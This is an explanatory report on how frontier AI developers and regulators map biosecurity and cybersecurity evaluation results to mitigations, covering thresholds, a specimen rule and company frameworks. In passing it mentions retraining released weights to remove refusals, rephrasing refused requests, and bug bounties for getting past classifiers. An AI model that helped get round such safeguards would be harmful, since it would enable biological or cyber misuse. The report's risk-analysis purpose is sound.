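# From AI evaluation results to safety measures: guidelines for biosecurity and cybersecurity

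## What does it mean to map a test result to a safety measure?

Mapping a test result to a safety measure means deciding, preferably before the test, which results require an AI developer to adopt which mitigations. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm, and a test result protects people only if the developer acts on it. Developers test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Most of these models are large language models. Such a test, called an evaluation, might produce a score on a set of questions or a comparison between people who worked with the model and people who worked without it.

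Frontier safety frameworks are developers' policies for testing for severe risks and responding to the results. The first appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. METR, a research organisation that helped devise the idea, counted twelve frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe mitigations for deployed models, but only nine define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger mitigations are required.

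### From score to decision

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual design as an "if-then" structure: if a model reaches a certain ability, the developer must add protections and check that the remaining risk is acceptable. The full chain runs from a test score to a judgement about what the model can do, an estimate of risk, a required mitigation, the residual risk after mitigation, and a decision on whether to release the model.

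A hypothetical example shows how each link can fail even when the others don't. A developer tests a new model with 100 written questions about failed virology experiments. The model answers 72 correctly, compared with an average of 60 for specialists. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards (mitigations that the developer builds into the model or the service) for any model that can substantially help a person with only basic training in biology.

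The score of 72 may be wrong. If the questions leaked into the training data, the model may have memorised some answers, which would make the score too high. If the testers used the finished product, which declines dangerous-sounding questions, every refusal counted as a wrong answer and made the score too low. For this reason, testers often measure ability before the developer adds safeguards, then test the safeguards separately, as the Frontier Model Forum explained in a December 2024 brief on biological evaluations. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's review include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

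Even when a score is accurate, the developer still has to judge the model's capability. The test shows that the model can answer well-posed questions on paper, but the framework is about what a beginner could achieve in a laboratory with the model's help. A beginner may not know which question to ask, or may carry out a correct instruction badly. A score can also understate capability, because a model that scores poorly might still help a lot with tasks that the test left out.

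Even a correct judgement about a model's capability doesn't determine the risk. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and both depend on factors outside the model that test scores don't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain materials and equipment, and how quickly health authorities would respond.

The rule may then prescribe the wrong measure even if the developer has estimated the risk well. For example, refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, offers much weaker protection when the developer publishes the model's weights (its numerical parameters), because anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing.

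A developer who multiplies the failure rates of two suitable safeguards, without checking whether the same attempts defeat both, could understate the residual risk. Suppose each safeguard stops 90 of every 100 harmful attempts in testing. One attempt in 100 gets past both if their failures are independent, but ten get through if the same attempts defeat both, so the developer's estimate could be ten times too low.

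The last link needs a limit on residual risk. Without one, a company that is eager to release can call almost any remaining risk acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 16 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The framework earned partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But it did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition, and the assessors wanted a stated maximum risk, ideally with a probability.

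### Kinds of evaluation

Four kinds of evaluation supply most of the evidence at the start of the chain. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically. Benchmarks are a cheap, repeatable way to compare models, but they don't measure what a person would accomplish with a model's help. In an expert red-team exercise, specialists interact with the model to look for harmful abilities or weaknesses in its safeguards. They can discover dangers that fixed tests don't cover, but if they find nothing, it may only be because they lacked time or skill.

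Cybersecurity testers also use simulated networks, in which the model attacks computers set up for the test. These tests show whether a model can link many separate steps into a complete intrusion, but not how it would fare against a real organisation with its own defenders and peculiarities. The last kind of test is a controlled trial with people. It measures uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other resources available, such as an internet search. Researchers typically assign participants at random to work with or without the model. A trial comes closest to answering the question in the frameworks, but it uses volunteers instead of attackers and harmless tasks instead of dangerous ones.

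The subject of a test matters as much as its method. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to carry out laboratory or computational work autonomously. A high score on a test of general knowledge, such as textbook biology, is weak evidence about any of the other three.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

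The rule about beginners in the invented case is a capability threshold, and the developers' own rules in biology and cybersecurity take a similar form. A risk threshold, by contrast, is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that a developer or a society will accept. Other industries set such limits in numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI risk threshold might cap, in percentage points, the increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals will use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage.

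Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they address harm directly, but hold that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to decide releases by them. They propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator first states the acceptable risk. Analysts then build a risk model, which splits a harm scenario into steps with a probability or quantity for each, and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the analysts choose safeguards that would bring the estimate back under the limit. Day-to-day decisions then depend mainly on the capability threshold, which testers can check.

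A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to see the risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Capability thresholds have a different weakness. On their own, they can fail to account for the circumstances in which people will use the system, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Their wording is also often vague. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that risk thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. If that standard were applied to capability thresholds, "substantial help" in the invented framework would not meet it unless the text specified how much help, with which task, and compared with what.

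Regulators also sort models by how much computation was used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations poses systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use training computation only as a first filter, because it is a very imperfect proxy for risk.

The baseline matters for risk too. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly probability of some catastrophe without a new model and *p*<sub>1</sub> the probability with it. A limit on total risk restricts *p*<sub>1</sub>, while a limit on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what is already possible, restricts *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose *p*<sub>0</sub> starts at 1 per cent, the marginal limit is 0.2 percentage points, and each new model adds 0.1 points to whatever its predecessors made possible. Ten models in a row would pass the test, and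 the yearly probability would double to 2 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

A developer can prevent the creep by freezing the baseline at a chosen date. In the example, the third model would then exceed the limit. However, the developer may have to hold back a model that is no more dangerous than one a rival has already released, which harms the developer considerably and may protect the public very little. In 2025, companies used different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biology compared a model with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon's framework compared it with other publicly available research and existing tools.

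### The measures that a guideline can require

The list of available measures is fairly short. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes most of the ones for biology, and several of these also apply to cybersecurity.

- Refusal training teaches a model, through examples and feedback on its answers, to decline dangerous requests.
- Classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.
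- Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model does not learn it.
- Monitoring looks for signs of misuse in a user's activity over time, including patterns that no single request would reveal.
- Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that the developer withholds from the general public.
- Weight security protects the model's parameters against theft, and guidelines often grade it by the strongest attacker it should withstand.
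- DNA-synthesis screening happens outside the model: companies that make DNA to order check each order against databases of dangerous sequences and verify the customer.
- Software patching, also outside the model, closes security holes before attackers can exploit them.

When the Forum compared its members' frameworks in July 2025, it found refusal training and automated screening of inputs and outputs in all of them, and data filtering and custom-trained classifiers in some. It still classed identity checks on users as experimental or proposed. Access remains less settled than the other measures. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes frameworks and regulations for prescribing what developers must do as capability rises but including little about who may obtain that capability.

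Measures outside the model matter because a developer's safeguards cover only its own models. As training becomes cheaper, other developers can build equally capable models and release them without safeguards. DNA-synthesis screening works the same way regardless of which model a customer consulted, if any.

### The laboratory precedent

Microbiologists faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. In the American system, risk groups classify microbes and biosafety levels classify precautions, both on a scale of 1 to 4. Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* gives the risk group definitions from the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults, and group 2 agents are associated with disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Agents in groups 3 and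 4 are associated with serious or lethal disease. A treatment or preventive may exist for group 3, but usually not for group 4. At biosafety level 4, according to a chart from North Dakota State University, staff shower on the way out, handle material in enclosed cabinets or wear air-supplied suits, and work in a separate building or isolated zone.

Because the numbers match, people may assume that a group 3 microbe always requires a level 3 laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that its earlier manuals had encouraged this mistake. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) explains that the risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. For example, a vial of blood that contains Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory workers until they come into contact with the blood. Under the new edition, laboratories therefore use a risk assessment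 to choose among core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment. In the United States, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the NIH, also relies on risk assessment, because no single document can list every combination of risk and mitigation.

Much of this also applies to AI. Like a risk group, a capability threshold classifies a hazard, and experience in biosafety is a reason not to treat that classification as the whole risk assessment. Under WHO's manual, a laboratory may have to add controls or stop the work if the residual risk is unacceptable. Even the risk groups depend partly on whether a treatment exists. In cybersecurity, the danger of a given ability likewise depends on whether defenders have patched the flaws it could exploit.

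Other features of biosafety levels transfer badly to AI. They guard against accidents, whereas most of the AI rules at issue here guard against people who intend harm and adapt. Someone whose request is refused can rephrase it, but a virus does not look for a way around a laboratory's filter. David Manheim, in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), adds that pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which medicine has studied at length, while AI could do damage through computers, infrastructure and institutions. He also objected that biology had established safety standards and AI had none, but this is now partly out of date. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. One commenter replied to Manheim that an analogy can only succeed or fail on the particular point it supports, which seems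 right. It makes sense to borrow the laboratory's graded, pre-arranged response, but not the permanence of its classification.

A pathogen's properties are fairly stable, so a laboratory can usually classify a strain once and rely on the result for years. An AI model's abilities can rise after the test, when users find better prompts, connect the model to search engines or specialised biological software, or train it further. Further training can also restore knowledge that the developer tried to remove. A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore holds only for the tools, prompts and training that the testers tried, so a framework has to specify when the developer must test again. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's review specified this.

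## Who writes these guidelines, and what must each rule specify?

Most of the guidelines that connect test results to mitigations are written by AI developers, an industry body that several of them belong to, and a few policy institutes. The European Union has also appointed experts to write a code of practice. Small changes in how these writers word thresholds and measures can determine whether a rule delays a release or never applies.

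### The authors and their interests

Each developer writes its own frontier safety framework and can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was the ninth version in under three years. Developers know their models better than anyone else and have to make the mitigations work. But they lose money when a rule delays a product, which gives them a reason to prefer thresholds that their next model won't reach.

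Developers have the same interests in legislation. In October 2026, critics attacked Anthropic over a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made, including a delay to its Mythos model, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The Frontier Model Forum writes its briefs after discussions among member companies and outside specialists. One brief describes what it calls an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Companies that agree on a rule need not fear losing customers to one another by following it, but they may agree only on what the most reluctant member will accept. Other briefs do not set rules. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) outlines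 considerations for research and coordination on AI agents that work with specialised biological software.

Policy institutes don't sell models, so they can recommend measures that would hurt a developer's revenue. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would tie each user's access to the level of risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, written by researchers from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute GovAI and Stanford. They ask developers to disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result informed their decisions.

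These institutes have interests too. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the EU's AI Office, in a consortium that includes GovAI and SaferAI. An institute paid to do such testing may recommend more of it. The guidelines also come from a small group of people. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a co-author of Koessler's paper on risk thresholds, helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Such overlap brings expertise to the drafting, but several apparently separate guidelines may share the same blind spots as a result.

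The EU's Code of Practice involved far wider consultation than any company framework. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the law firm CMS's *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025). Companies that sign must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and stay below it, as AI Frontiers explained in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Partnership on AI, one of the groups consulted, welcomed the final text in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* but asked for more guidance on what developers should tell the public.

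NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, have convened a working group on testing models for dangerous biological abilities, with technical input from SecureBio. Its experts come from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, whereas all six members of the Frontier Model Forum in mid-2025 were American companies. The group will compare published methods, agree on terms, set a minimum standard for reporting results and study how thresholds for action affect the use of those results. NTI explains that a result depends on the model and on how testers set it up, so two laboratories may report different abilities for the same system. The group covers only biology, and the conventions it publishes will be voluntary.

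Some of those affected by the rules have little part in writing them. Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy gives no formal role to health authorities, or to the DNA-synthesis companies that would have to stop a dangerous order if the model's safeguards failed. The rules may not cover the makers of specialised biological models at all. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the EU AI Act ambiguous about whether its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to ESM3, which was trained on protein data, and concludes that it would be desirable to apply them.

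### Deciding before the alarm

Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, uses a decision he made in 2023 to argue for written triggers. H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

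Panjabi advised waiting. His team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained human-to-human transmission. The team and health officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years and found no unexpected rise in cases. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that the trigger protected the team from ignoring a real emergency and from escalating a false one. Since no pandemic followed, the episode is better evidence that the trigger guards against escalating a false emergency than that it guards against ignoring a real one.

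He thinks that AI policy lacks this discipline. Several AI companies have signed a voluntary White House accord, but it leaves them largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act. Panjabi proposes three triggers, each with an action:

- If someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement, independent evaluators should red-team models before release.
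- If someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA-synthesis company, or runs one through an automated laboratory, biological design systems need watermarks and tracing tools.
- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, DNA-synthesis companies, remotely operated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers should face wider screening.

These triggers concern what people achieve with AI, and Panjabi excludes cases where a model merely answered a dangerous question. But some of the actions he proposes have to come before their triggers. A synthesis company will struggle to recognise an AI-generated sequence unless the design software already marks its output, and independent red-teaming is one of the main ways to discover that beginners can now solve experts' problems. In 2023, Panjabi's team could use hospital data that officials were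 already collecting. AI has no comparable surveillance system, so a government that waited for these events before building one might never learn that they had happened.

### The parts of a usable rule

GovAI wants developers to take a similar approach under EU law. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already assess and mitigate biological risks, but they have considerable discretion over how to evaluate those risks and report them to the AI Office. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, makes nine recommendations. One of its five priorities is to "map capability thresholds to named responses".

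The report gives three reasons for tightening the requirements. Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare. They test mainly for ordinary public release and less consistently for arrangements such as trusted access. The AI Office can see little of how they escalate and respond to worrying findings. Named responses would help most with the third problem, because the Office could check whether a particular finding led to a particular measure. Some of the nine recommendations depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised code.

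A usable rule must specify more than the response. The invented example below has seven parts, and its figures are illustrations, not recommendations.

| Part | Invented specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Threat actor | One person with an undergraduate science degree and no professional laboratory experience |
| Triggering evidence | In a controlled trial on harmless stand-in tasks, with at least 80 such people in each group, the observed share who finish is at least 10 percentage points higher with the model, safeguards off, than with internet search alone |
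| Named mitigation | Classifiers screen all biology requests and answers in every public product |
| Required performance | Outside testers, using requests the developer has never seen, find that the classifiers stop at least 95 per cent of harmful requests and at most 1 per cent of ordinary ones |
| Deadline | Before public release, even if the trial is unfinished; for a model already public, within 14 days of the result, or the developer withdraws it |
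| Person responsible | The head of safety certifies compliance; only the board can grant an exception, and it must publish its reasons within a week |
| Condition for relaxing | Two outside trials, at least six months apart and with the best tools then available, each find a difference below 5 points |

Without a stated threat actor, the developer could recruit doctoral students for the trial. They might already know most of what the model could tell them, so the trial would find little uplift even if the model greatly helped beginners. The threat actor also determines how strong a mitigation must be. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that one of its security standards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the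 larger biological danger came from many users getting around its safeguards.

If the trigger is vague, people can accept the same test result and disagree about what it requires. Suppose 12 of 80 participants finish the tasks with the model and 4 of 80 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, so the specimen rule applies. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 19. If the trigger were only "significant uplift", the developer could stress the low end and a critic the high end. The specimen rule avoids this dispute by using the observed difference.

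A trigger also has to use evidence that someone can collect. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, suggests measures such as the time participants take in an uplift trial or how much human correction the model needs. Its author doesn't claim the expertise to set the levels. Cheaper evidence may be enough for weaker models. Under the template in METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a developer may treat a model as safe if it is behind the frontier of a chosen date, scores well below experts and earlier frontier models on inexpensive benchmarks, and has no special training on chemical or biological data. A model that fails any of these conditions is not presumed safe.

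If a rule calls for "stronger safeguards" without naming any, a developer could comply by adding a warning to its terms of service. If the rule names classifiers but sets no required performance, the developer could install ones that stop only a third of harmful requests. The rule also needs a limit on false alarms. Without one, a developer could comply by blocking most biology questions, then come under pressure from researchers to weaken the classifiers. Even with a limit, some ordinary questions will be blocked. If users ask a million biology questions and 100 are harmful, classifiers that just meet the specimen standard stop 95 harmful questions and about 10,000 ordinary ones.

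Anthropic has set itself at least one goal with both a performance level and a date. It aimed to have, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Outsiders can see what Anthropic promised and when, but the company wrote the comparison itself, whereas under the specimen outside testers do the measuring.

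A missing deadline is most harmful when tests are slow. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of biological uplift but found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer allowed to wait for the result might release several models in the meantime. The specimen rule therefore requires classifiers before release, whether or not the trial is complete.

Each rule should name who is responsible, because otherwise each department can assume that another has acted. Naming someone also shows where a conflict of interest lies. Anthropic leaves the final judgement on its regular risk reports to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. When the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. In the specimen, the head of safety cannot waive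 the rule, and the board can do so only in public, where making an exception would be embarrassing.

A rule needs a condition for relaxing it. Otherwise the restriction can outlast the danger, or the company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. The specimen sets the threshold for lifting the measure at 5 points, well below the 10 that trigger it, so that chance variation between trials doesn't switch the classifiers on and off. Anthropic addresses a related problem in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, where it says it will try to avoid weakening a goal simply because the company failed to reach it.

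### Anthropic's three-column table

The third major version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for all frontier developers. A table lists both beside capability thresholds, some of which also depend on how people use the AI. Two of the table's four rows cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, one covers automated research, and none is devoted to cyberattacks.

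The columns differ most clearly in the biology rows. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve existing protections, including classifiers and controls on trusted users. The standard in the right column is a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard.

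It makes no such prediction for models that could replace the rare experts needed to create novel weapons. For those models, it plans protections that are at least as strong as its current ones and cover more uses, and it promises to identify worrying threats and advise policymakers. The recommendation for the industry goes further, and would probably require securing model weights to about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

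Anthropic's reason for the split is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's essay on the rewrite, adds that some measures for more capable models may be impossible without government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

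The table shows the gap between what Anthropic believes is needed and what it promises. Anthropic's risk reports must discuss whether the company meets the recommended standard in the right column, but that standard is not binding. Anthropic will follow it only in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors, and other developers never agreed to it. Anthropic's promises in the middle column are closer to rules, but most of their deadlines are in the Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments.

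### Detailed rules or case-by-case judgement

Anthropic has moved from detailed rules towards judgement. Its first policy, in 2023, specified how often to test, which tasks to use and a safety margin to allow for further training. In 2024, the company replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. By 2026, it had also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need, because it found such lists "overly rigid".

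Some early problems support that view. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page where it did not meet the letter of its first rules. It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit because the teams wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities. In one area, it did not design the tests to establish the required safety margin because no available technique could do so with confidence. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

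The same record also supports making rules detailed. Anthropic could identify a three-day delay only because the policy stated a number of days. Detailed rules let engineers, customers and regulators predict what a test result will mean, and they help employees who want to delay a launch. Anthropic says its earlier, more specific standard led it to develop better classifiers for chemical and biological content.

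However, detailed rules are easier to game. A developer that knew the 10-point trigger in the specimen could try to stay below it by recruiting unusually skilled participants, giving them too little time with the model or choosing tasks in which it helps little. An expert who can consider all the evidence is harder to fool with one favourable result, but that expert may work for the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that organisations may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide whether a safety argument is adequate.

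Even a detailed rule can be disputed, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. The company considers the threshold met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at twice the baseline rate. Under its policy, if a baseline year multiplies effective scale by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic still had to clarify the definition in April and July 2026. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, according to the newsletter writer Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking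 that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

Days later, Zinner reports, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The numerical definition still required judgement, but it gave an outside reviewer something to calculate and dispute. The response was less definite than the trigger, as Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

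Detail therefore seems most useful for the parts of a rule that a developer can settle before testing: the threat actor, the minimum response, the deadline and the person responsible. Rules need to leave more room for judgement about evidence, because tests go out of date and no list covers every warning sign. A guideline can limit abuse of that judgement by allowing people to use it to add safeguards but not to waive them. For example, the head of safety could require classifiers after a trial found a difference of 7 points if other signs were alarming, but could not waive them after a difference of 12. This would sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, so the developer would need a realistic condition for relaxing them.

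## Which results call for which measures in biology?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each set two levels of biological danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a CB-1 threshold for known weapons and a CB-2 threshold for novel ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together and has a lower "tracked" level and a higher "critical" one.

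Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety rules took effect in July 2026 and Google published version 3.1 of its rules in April 2026, but OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025. OpenAI began rewriting its rules after a new model, Astra, neared the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two models from November, still uses the old levels.

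The table paraphrases all six. OpenAI's wording comes from the appendix to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which compares the thresholds of the Forum's member companies.

| Level | Actor assumed | What the model can do | How the developer judges it | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables the actor to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, some with indicative pass marks | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
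| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or make a regulated or novel threat without human intervention | A separate group of tests | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No fixed tests; evidence and argument in risk reports | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence, security controls |
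| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Replace that specialist in developing a novel weapon | As for CB-1 | Protections at least as strong, for more uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| Google, tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Give uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Early-warning evaluations and expert analysis | Safeguards and an approved estimate of residual risk before external release |
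| Google, critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Give uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | The same, with an alert threshold set below the level | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended standard of weight security |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for models that could open new ones.

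### How a developer decides that a model has reached a level

OpenAI comes closest to using a pass mark. In October 2026, it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations only. One of its tests measures knowledge of biological risk, and OpenAI regards a score of 80 per cent as indicating High capability. The model answered each question 32 times, and its most common answer was correct for 78.3 per cent of the questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). But it also refused 9.4 per cent of them. Refusal training can hide what a model knows, so OpenAI calculated a second score, 85.0 per cent, that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

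The model was therefore below the threshold on one count and above it on the other, and OpenAI used the more cautious count. After this adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the thresholds for High on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept it in that category. OpenAI added that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological evaluations. Four concern laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and hazardous knowledge, the kind of help a novice would need. The other four use specific problems in protein and microbial biology. For the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI separated the tests for High from those for Critical and concluded that both models were High. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that scores fell slightly on the High tests and showed a small net gain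 on the Critical ones. thezvi doubts that the models are Critical but is not confident that they aren't.

OpenAI has also started to use tests that it calls exploratory, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). In one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. In another, the model proposes new methods in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. In a third, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. This third test is the most relevant to the part of the Critical threshold that involves no human, but a simulation cannot show how a model would cope with contaminated samples or faulty equipment.

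Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier conclusion. Because a model could cross a critical level between assessments, Google sets an alert threshold below that level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan.

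The plan usually consists of mitigations. But if the staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, they may change the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy. A company could also change the threshold to avoid an inconvenient alarm, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference because the framework gives no values for the alert thresholds.

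Anthropic's policy abandoned fixed tests in 2024 and still does not specify which evaluations decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Without specified evaluations, nobody outside the company can tell from a test score whether a model has reached CB-1. This matters less for CB-1, because Anthropic already applies the protections, than for CB-2, which calls for wider ones.

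### Why help for non-experts came first

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of six companies and found slight variations of one threshold in all of them. A model meets this threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The companies agreed on little else. Some also had thresholds for experts, but there was full consensus only that developers should measure uplift for low-skilled actors.

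One reason for the convergence is that language models can supply specialised knowledge, instructions and advice on failed experiments, which people used to get from years of training or from a colleague. If a lack of expertise has kept most people from making biological weapons, a model that provides that expertise could greatly increase the number of people able to try. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in a million would attempt an attack if able. A group of 1,000 specialists would contain 0.001 such people on average, while ten million science graduates would contain ten. This is why a developer can worry more about modest help to a large group than about a lot of help to a small one.

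Known weapons are also likely to become a problem sooner, since a model can help with them using existing knowledge. And help for non-experts is easier to test. The Forum points out that uplift studies do not need biosafety experts as participants, so a developer can recruit volunteers with ordinary science degrees. To test whether a model could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists, a developer would need a task that only those specialists can do, and some of those specialists to judge the results.

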